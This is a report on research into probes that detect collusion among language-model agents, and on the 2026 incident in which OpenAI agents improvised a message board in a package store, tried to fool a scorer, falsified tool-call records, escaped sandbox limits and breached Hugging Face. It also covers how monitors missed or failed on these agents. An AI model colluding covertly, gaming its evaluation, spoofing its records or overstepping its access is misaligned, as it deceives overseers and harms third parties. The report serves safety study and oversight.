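In NARCBench, the colluders differ from the honest agents in both their behavior and their prompts. Each colluder's standing prompt contains a secret instruction, which the model processes every time it writes a message. A probe could score perfectly by detecting that instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents, but neither group had a secret instruction, so this check couldn't show whether the probe was detecting collusion or just the instruction. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested a better check, using an agent that knows about the scheme but doesn't take part.

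Mohsin and Rahman ran that comparison and several others in November 2026. In their main test, committees of Qwen3-14B agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence favored one option, and a hidden subset of the agents tried to get the committee to choose the other, called the target.

| Group | What sets it apart | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Some agents get a secret motive, an instruction to steer the vote unnoticed, and a private channel | 1,000 |
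| Honest coordination | Some agents get the private channel and a request to check the evidence carefully together | 600 |
| Refusal | Some agents get the colluders' brief and invitation, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 |
| Open preference | Some agents lean toward the target and may argue for it if they disclose their interest | 150 |
| Open pressure | The chair tells everyone that budget and deadlines favor the target | 150 |
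| Control | None of these | 700 |

The researchers added the middle four groups after the first version of the benchmark proved too easy. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on that version, but it also flagged every "colluder" that had nobody to collude with. To keep probes from memorizing phrases, the researchers wrote each instruction in five ways and tested every probe on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data.

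They compared how several monitors performed just before the vote, with each set to flag 1% of the runs without collusion. The stronger probe in the table was trained on all the comparison groups, while Rose and colleagues' method uses only colluders and the honest agents alongside them.

| Monitor | Collusion attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' recipe, retrained on these committees | 6% | 0.78 |
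| Classifier that counts words in the public messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% | 0.67 |
| Stronger probe | 86% | 0.99 |

Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls in tests of this kind, and two of them affect how to interpret the stronger probe's seemingly clear lead.

### Counting only the successes

An attempt succeeds when every colluder votes for the target. A monitor that sees the votes can therefore recognize success without detecting any coordination.

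Suppose two agents try to collude in ten runs and succeed in four. In the other six, neither agent votes for the target, and nobody votes for it in ten honest runs. One monitor flags any run in which somebody votes for the target. Another uses only the discussion, and flags three of the four successes and five of the six failures. Neither monitor flags an honest run.

| Monitor | Successes caught | AUROC, successes only | All attempts caught | AUROC, all attempts |
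|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the votes | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Uses the discussion | 3 of 4 | 0.88 | 8 of 10 | 0.90 |

The first monitor looks better when only successful collusion counts, but the second looks better when failed attempts count too. The first monitor detects no collusion before the vote, when an alarm could still change the outcome.

The detectors all did worse before the vote than after it. The rule "flag any run with a vote for the target" had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught no attempts before it. Two LLM judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The stronger probe declined much less, catching 98% of successful attempts after the vote and 86% of all attempts before it.

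Mohsin and Rahman say that the committee part of NARCBench has this flaw. Rose and colleagues did discard 14 of their 50 collusion runs because the pair didn't both vote for the target or showed no sign of coordinating. Their December version is inconsistent about when the committee activations were taken, giving the discussion in one passage and the vote in another.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

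The second pitfall is more serious for probes. Probes retrained on the new committees using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46).

The stronger probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but a refuser's prompt contains a note saying that it has refused, and the probe could have relied on that note. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the brief and the private messages from the text and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less on a code-review task (to 0.75) and with two larger models (to 0.77 and 0.80), so the brief accounted for most of the signal but not all. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe's training data included no colluders' messages without a brief.

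Another test avoids that problem by looking at runs in which the colluders received the brief but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the colluders acted and 5% of runs in which agents refused. It usually raised the alarm in the round when the brief arrived, before the agents had done much.

A different kind of detector, described in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), had the same weakness. It flags agents whose activations drift too far from an average of normal ones. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step because the code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators. Xu and colleagues designed the detector to find agents that an attacker has compromised, not colluding ones.

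### When the public record contains little evidence

The third pitfall is comparing probes with text monitors that have less information. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The stronger probe caught 77% of these attempts, but the secret brief, which the text monitors couldn't access, probably helped.

To estimate how much a text monitor could achieve, Mohsin and Rahman labeled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. It caught 5% of the attempts on committees and 36% on code review, while the probe caught 86% and 87%. They call this classifier the best possible reader of what agents argue in public, but the word-counting classifier and the LLM judge in the earlier table both caught more on committees, so its results are not a limit on text monitors in general. Still, much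 of the probe's lead came from access to different information.

### What remains after the controls

The refusers in these tests had not really chosen to refuse, since the note specified their decision. In further runs, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the brief and let them choose whether to join. They trained a "decision probe" to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. Because both groups had the brief, the probe could not separate them by detecting it.

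| Comparison | Stronger probe (AUROC) | Decision probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents free to choose, joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best version of the decision probe caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents honestly coordinating in private, as many useful teams do. A 1% false alarm rate would also be far too high for the expense system, where misbehavior is rare.

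Mohsin and Rahman also tried the reverse test, in which agents had a collusive goal but no brief. They trained a copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the brief removed, until it pushed for the target without instructions. The stronger probe separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the text of an instruction, although it may have picked up some other trace of the colluders' writing style. It still wasn't usable as an alarm, because at its original threshold it flagged every run with a trained colluder but also 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents.

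Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, though they call this an interpretation that they did not test directly. It fits the evidence better than either simpler account. A probe that detected only the brief should have failed on the agents trained without one, and a probe that detected the decision to collude should not have flagged so many agents that never acted. Rose and colleagues' results are still useful as a measure of how well probes find agents told to collude, but they don't show that a probe can tell which of those agents went along with it.

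The blackjack game gives the best evidence that activations can contain the collusion itself. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses a method that translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce. After the sender's casual remark, the receiver's activations contained words associated with the correct count in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the count. When the same agent had honest instructions, they did so in at most 10% of hands. The researchers then swapped the parts of the activations that represented "hot" and "negative", and the receiver misread 57% of low counts as high, up from 2%. The secret instruction alone can't explain these results, because it stayed the same from hand to hand while the count changed.

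### Collusion that nobody asked for

A company is unlikely to tell its own agents to collude, so it is more relevant to test whether probes detect collusion that develops without an instruction. Both teams tried this with a game in which two agents must check each other's work but can't send the log needed to do so. *PROVE* (2026) reports that the agents began approving each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

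Probes trained on instructed collusion did poorly. Three of Rose and colleagues' five methods performed at chance, and the best scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that counted words scored 0.89.

The two teams disagree about how visible the collusion was. Mohsin and Rahman say agents stated it openly, but Rose and colleagues' LLM judge found it in the text of only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. The teams studied different sets of runs. Agents may also describe a relaxed standard without calling it a deal, so a judge's count depends heavily on the instructions it is given. Rose and colleagues say some of these agents may simply have shown poor judgment.

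Molinari and Bettineschi propose a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents' activations share and the other agents' don't. It averaged 0.92 on the committee scenarios but only 0.52 on the unfamiliar work tasks, because it assumes that honest agents all have the same role. The four expense-claim agents each have a different role. The detector may also respond to a brief that two agents share, and nobody has published a test of it with agents that refuse to collude.

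Agents might also learn to hide from a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents that a monitor was watching their internal state, the share of collusion attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from a general drop in the probe's scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. They did not test agents trained to evade the probe.

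### Who could run a probe

A company that uses a closed model through an interface can't see its activations, so the vendor would have to run the probe. Rose and colleagues note that vendors can do this with their own models. The vendor would also need to know which requests came from the same team of agents, because a group score requires every agent's score. Neither paper tested probes on a closed commercial model.

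An organization would also need to adjust the threshold for its own tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Correcting this requires examples of honest traffic from the new task, but no examples of collusion.

A company that runs open models itself can do all of this, but it can also read its agents' prompts, where a secret instruction would be visible. A probe is more useful when the harmful instruction is hidden in a document, as in the ServiceNow ticket, or when an agent has learned a bad goal in training. If the team includes an outside agent, the company has to rely on that agent's messages and on behavioral measures such as Colosseum's.

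## The message board OpenAI's agents built in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI turned an internal software service into a message board, used it to look for ways to cheat on a test, and finally attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the colluding agents in most of the tests described so far, they had not been given a private channel or told to collude.

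All of this happened during training and evaluation. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the most the models could do. It had also intended to isolate each agent in its own sandbox with its own task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the software and instructions around its commercial products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary companies would do such things.

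OpenAI published that account on August 26, along with a longer technical report. Three researchers from outside the company released the other main account the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in OpenAI's records during six days at its offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

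### How notes in a package store became a message board

Agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from the internet. To limit the sandboxes' direct internet access, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores packages and supplies them on request. According to OpenAI's technical report, many agents shared one login to this store.

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. While looking for a way around the block, it happened to write a file to the store. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13 on, other agents exploring the store found notes like this one and added their own.

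The agents could do this with the login they had been given, without exploiting any flaw. The store had become an unsanctioned channel, a shared service that agents use to communicate although nobody provided it for that purpose. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Before any agent had written a message, an agent could see which packages others had fetched and so learn that other agents were running.

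By July 4 the agents were using the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's incident responders did not yet understand what the board was. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new jobs the shared login. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new board. They could no longer write to the store with the shared login, so they created folders there and used the folder names as messages, which required no more permission than installing a package.

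### The size of the second board

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days.

Late on July 8, an agent that became known on the board as PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it, so agents came up with the idea of a message board at least twice that day. Newcomers quickly worked out how to reply. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

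By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows how Wijk and colleagues sorted what they could identify.

| Type | Number, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments | 3,810 |
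| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about one message in twenty was mainly about coordination. Most of the rest looked like posts on any technical forum. A folder name holds little text, so agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. These fragments made up at least 87% of all entries, so a monitor that sampled the raw entries would have found it hard to see even what kinds of messages the agents were posting.

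The counts are probably close to right. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 agent transcripts for their senders. They identified the likely sender of 99, so their data can't be missing many participants. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services, but apparently much less.

The investigators' findings about what the agents were trying to do are less certain. The three of them had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also run some of the agents in the attack, though an unreleased research model ran about 95% of them. The investigators found that their analysis agents made errors and often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading.

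OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that outside groups can't be fully independent if they rely on a company for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, but they say they stand by their conclusions.

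### A coordinator, assignments and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on everything the group had tried. The handoff resembled those in designed systems, but no developer had arranged it.

The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, who often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. (With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.)

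Even so, the coordinator sent only about 10% of the assignments made while it was active, and other agents organized the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the coordinator would probably have slowed the group without ending its work.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources:

- HOLD asked others to wait.
- VETO blocked a proposal.
- STOP told others to end what they were doing.
- An "owner" was the agent in charge of a shared file or piece of work.

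These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to replace it. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

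At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply, and went ahead. OpenAI quotes a complaint from agents whose work queue was blocked by other agents that had ignored their requests to pause.

Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, much as A2A lets an agent's owner sign its card. At least 19 agents published keys, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages. Signing helped only if the reader checked the signature, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

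### Agents that risked their own tasks

Within hours of the first message, the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. The agents didn't think this would be enough. Some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them.

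The agents on the board therefore spent much of their effort looking for a way to fool the scorer, including by falsifying records. Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that performed them. On July 9, for example, an agent with little budget left volunteered to try something that might crash its sandbox. It announced the test and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment, and other agents soon posted warnings not to repeat it.

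The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, and they could be insistent. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to "please honor commit", arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead. In another exchange, an agent received permission for its experiment only on condition that it accept "permadeath".

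Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism toward peers, and some cases fit that description well. Several agents set up scripts to send the board information about the scorer after the agents had been shut down, when the answer could no longer help them. Other volunteers had less to lose because they were nearly out of budget or thought they would fail anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own just before submitting its task, judging that the risk of failing outweighed the benefit to the others.

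Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scoring check that didn't exist, and OpenAI says their efforts didn't improve their scores. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents had agreed on a false claim that came from a real paper. The claim was plausible and very hard to test from inside a run, because scoring began only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped.

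### How agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

Information shared on the board helped agents get around the block on internet access and, between July 11 and 13, break into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private data and code. On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part in this effort rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the first report of success. Agents who found the board during this period usually joined in soon after.

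That figure covers the 533 agents active on the board at the time, most of whom had come there because they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. It doesn't show that nine in ten agents in general would join an attack if invited.

Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents who joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the labels closely.

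| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or the division of labor | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

(The table leaves out one motive, which concerned resetting the test software.)

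The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer, since many of them already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. Both motives appear in most of the transcripts.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and another that continued but avoided changing or restarting Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away" and quotes two of them, one of which called the activity "clearly unethical". A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the number of agents that refused. The investigators found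 no agent that tried to tell a person and at most six that considered doing so.

The attack slowed early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Four explanations

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: agents cheated to earn higher scores, persisted on impossible tasks, communicated without authorization, and adopted one another's goals. The table groups the causes by who supplied the evidence.

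| Cause | Evidence from OpenAI | Evidence from Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198 | The board's founder and many other agents wrote that their tasks were impossible |
| Persistence | Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board | Some agents had budgets for several days of work |
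| Training that rewarded cooperation | Serious kinds of unauthorized communication increased during one training run | Outside the scope, though one researcher suggested it |
| Adopting peers' goals | Examples of agents that dropped their objections after a message from another agent | Assignments and a wish to help peers appear among the motives for joining the attack |

The evidence on impossible tasks is the strongest. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark, which implies that an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. Their estimate is probably higher than 22% because a model can sometimes get the right flag by another route.

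Persistence is harder to separate from task difficulty. An agent that can't solve its task keeps reasoning until it runs out of budget, and the longer it runs, the more chances it has to come across the board. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, was far more common among the attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the accounts don't include the number of agents running on each model.

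The explanation from training relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. The company trains its models, partly with reinforcement learning, to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for good results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a channel. Typically, one agent left a note as a memory aid, and another found it and realized that other agents were present. Some of these agents then earned rewards, which reinforced the behavior.

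The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat during the run OpenAI measured, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while the first board existed. All this makes the explanation plausible, and it would help explain why agents so often came up with the same idea independently. But no outsider has checked the training data.

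In OpenAI's best example of an agent adopting a peer's goal, an agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but reasoned that its task didn't permit this and paused. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give permission. ServiceNow's agents accepted each other's requests in much the same way.

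The motives in the earlier table suggest that such cases were a minority. About a quarter of the agents who joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment or the division of labor, while nearly all wanted something they thought would help them pass the test. Most seem to have used the board as a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

This also affects how much of the incident counts as emergent misbehavior. Testing a single agent could have revealed the cheating, since the agent in the May 8 training run was already trying to get around the block on internet access. It would not have revealed the assignments, the volunteers or the shared false belief about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

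### Agents on a public wiki

A second case came to light in September 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a small German-language wiki. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, did most of the work. People had edited the 25-year-old wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade.

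Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these agents had to answer a timed series of questions, usually five, by looking things up online. OpenAI apparently meant them to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way to post. In late May they began saving lists of useful links. From June 16 they wrote to one another directly, shared answers, and passed on ways around the limits of their sandboxes. When one agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

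Regular posting ended on June 22, the day after computers linked to OpenAI first visited the site. Von Arx and colleagues believe the agents posting there were a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers. If so, two groups of agents turned to unsanctioned channels at almost the same time, since the first known attempt to edit a public wiki came on May 11 and the first note in the package store on May 12. The wiki preserves most of what the agents posted, but OpenAI holds the record of their reasoning, so outsiders can't study their motives as Wijk and colleagues did for the other board.

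OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. In *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), Reuters quoted the company as saying on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards and that such incidents called for more openness. According to Nolan, OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behavior, and did not say when it had learned of the posts. Eleven days later, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data.

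## What OpenAI's monitoring caught and missed

About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI knew that agents were using the package store as a message board. Security staff came across the board again on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and let the agents carry on. The monitoring had large gaps, but the company received some useful warnings and failed to follow them up.

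### The signals and the decisions

Nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date (2026) | What staff learned | Who knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent was using the board, and there had been forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | None reported |
| June 27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines | Security responders and on-call staff | Let the run continue |
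| July 5 | Agents had administrator control of the store | Incident responders | Take the store offline, rebuild it and block the flaw |
| July 7 | The rebuilt store was running | Not reported | Resume the cybersecurity tests |
| July 19 | Accounts linked to the store were making unusual requests | Security responders | Investigate, then stop the active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Agents had stored Hugging Face credentials on another company's platform | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Block ExploitGym entirely |

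The report gives little detail about the sighting in late May or whom the team told about it. Around that time, agents began using the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board.

By June 27 the agents had made themselves administrators of the store. A security tool detected a port sweep, a check of many machines for open connections that often precedes a break-in. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found the board, but apparently didn't discover that the agents had taken over the store. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but it's possibly because ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so an alarm about hacking could look like the test working normally.

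The takeover was discovered only after the store crashed. Responders treated it as a server break-in and repaired the server. The leaders in charge of detection and response still didn't know about the board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. After the repair, the agents could still post messages as folder names, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8 they were back on the public internet.

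OpenAI reports no alerts during the next eleven days, which included the whole attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert. Responders found the Hugging Face credentials while investigating the alert. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package store.

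In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Stopping the research model took longer. Staff reported all work with that family of models shut down by July 23, then found another version on July 29.

### Failures to detect and failures to act

A better monitor would have fixed only some of these problems. Detection failed from June 26 to July 5, while agents controlled the store, and again from July 8 to July 19. But it worked on June 27, when an alarm went off and the people who investigated correctly identified the board. The mistakes in that case were deciding to continue and not passing the finding to the leaders who handled the outage.

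The late-May sighting is harder to classify. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told someone who did nothing.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, gave a partly different explanation in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Chen blamed both insufficient security controls and models that had improved faster than expected. His explanation fits the undetected break-in better than it fits the June 27 incident, when a control had caught the agents.

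Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The criticism seems fair, though stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in July with an empty store and came up with the message board again. To prevent that, someone would have had to recognize in June that separate agents could reach one another through the store, and block this before the next test.

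### Why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring chain of thought, which Tarre (2026) described in March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A language model read the reasoning and tool calls of the company's internal coding agents and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on this coding work rather than on research runs, which include training and evaluation.

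OpenAI had switched off the hacking filters for the tests. Unlike those filters, a monitor that only reads could have warned staff that something was wrong without changing the agents' scores.

Extending the March system to research might not have been enough, because it reviewed sessions after they ended, and some ExploitGym agents ran for days.

The reasoning itself was very revealing. "Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents," one agent wrote in a transcript that Wijk and colleagues quote. A monitor also doesn't have to catch every member of a group to discover its channel. Suppose it flags only 5% of the agents that find the board. The second board had 53 active agents after three hours, so the chance of at least one flag would be

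1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 93%

This assumes the monitor's misses are independent. Agents running on the same model reason in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss many others, and the real chance could be much lower.

Finding a channel is also easier than understanding how a group of agents is using it. To understand its use, a monitor has to match each message with the agents that wrote and read it. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the order of events. The monitor must also distinguish improvised channels from the collaboration tool that OpenAI's agents are allowed to use.

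### A steady rate of increasingly serious messages

In the training run that OpenAI reviewed after the incident, unauthorized communication became more serious while its overall rate stayed roughly flat.

An alarm based on the total number of unauthorized messages would have missed this change. For example, if agents sent 100 unauthorized messages per 10,000 tasks throughout training, the total would stay the same even if the number that shared data rose from 1 to 10. A company would need to count the serious messages separately, which requires reading the unauthorized messages and judging how serious each one is.

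The serious cases probably remained a small part of the total, since OpenAI had to plot them on an expanded scale. OpenAI also says that hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behavior, and a monitor running at the time would not have had the benefit of hindsight.

### What a replay with hindsight can show

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, if the system had been running at the time. The first confirmed breach was early on July 11, so the page would have gone out by early July 10.

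That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about the board. But recognizing a known incident in a replay of saved records doesn't show how well the monitor would do on a different incident, especially if its designers adjusted it after studying the known one.

The claim also doesn't include a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many false alarms would have drawn attention away from the one real page.

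A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the page. On June 27, staff had two weeks' warning and let the run continue. A page on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

### Two statements about falsified records

Any replay depends on accurate records, and the two main accounts seem to disagree about whether the records were accurate. Some agents trying to fool the scorer found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

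OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Both statements could be true. Graders and monitors may read a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received, though this isn't stated in either account. Or OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed a log after the system saved it. In that case, the log would be an accurate copy of a false reply from a tool. But the statements conflict if the monitors read the same transcripts and OpenAI means that those transcripts always showed what the agents did. Neither account contains enough detail to settle this, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before they published.

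The falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was small in scale and easy to spot. The agents had to take preparatory steps that appeared in the transcript. They could use the trick to hide what they did afterward, but not to read anything secretly. The researchers looked for subtler cases and found none, but they say they can't rule them out.

The agents showed no interest in falsifying their chain of thought, where at least 20% of them discussed tampering with their transcripts. A company in this position should therefore read the agents' reasoning as well as their tool calls. It could also compare the tool calls with records the agents can't reach, such as network logs kept on another machine.

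Most of the transcripts are also missing a small amount of activity, partly because sandboxes restarted. The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

### What the outside investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and they could only spot-check it. They did not notice the model lying to them, but say they might have missed it. They also worried that reading so many transcripts about collusion could make the model more inclined to collude.

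They sorted messages into types by searching for fixed text patterns, so the counts of each type depend little on the model's judgment. The accounts of why agents acted depend on it much more, so the model's tendency to side with the agents matters most there.

The limits on scope matter more for the history of the alerts. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the sighting in May and the alert in July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the research model, and OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't either.

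So no outsider has published a check of who knew what on June 27. David Krueger has objected that an outside group isn't fully independent when a company controls its access. His objection applies most strongly here, because the group had no access on this question.

Public authorities have tried to find out more. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to testify at a Senate hearing on September 30. In November, California's attorney general sued the company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports an accusation that OpenAI obstructed state investigations. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that its agents escaped containment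 more than 80 times. These claims are unproven, but the case could reveal internal records that the investigators never saw.

### The reforms so far

OpenAI announced most of its changes in August and gave an update on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The right-hand column below follows the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Area | August 2026 | November 2026 |
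|---|---|---|
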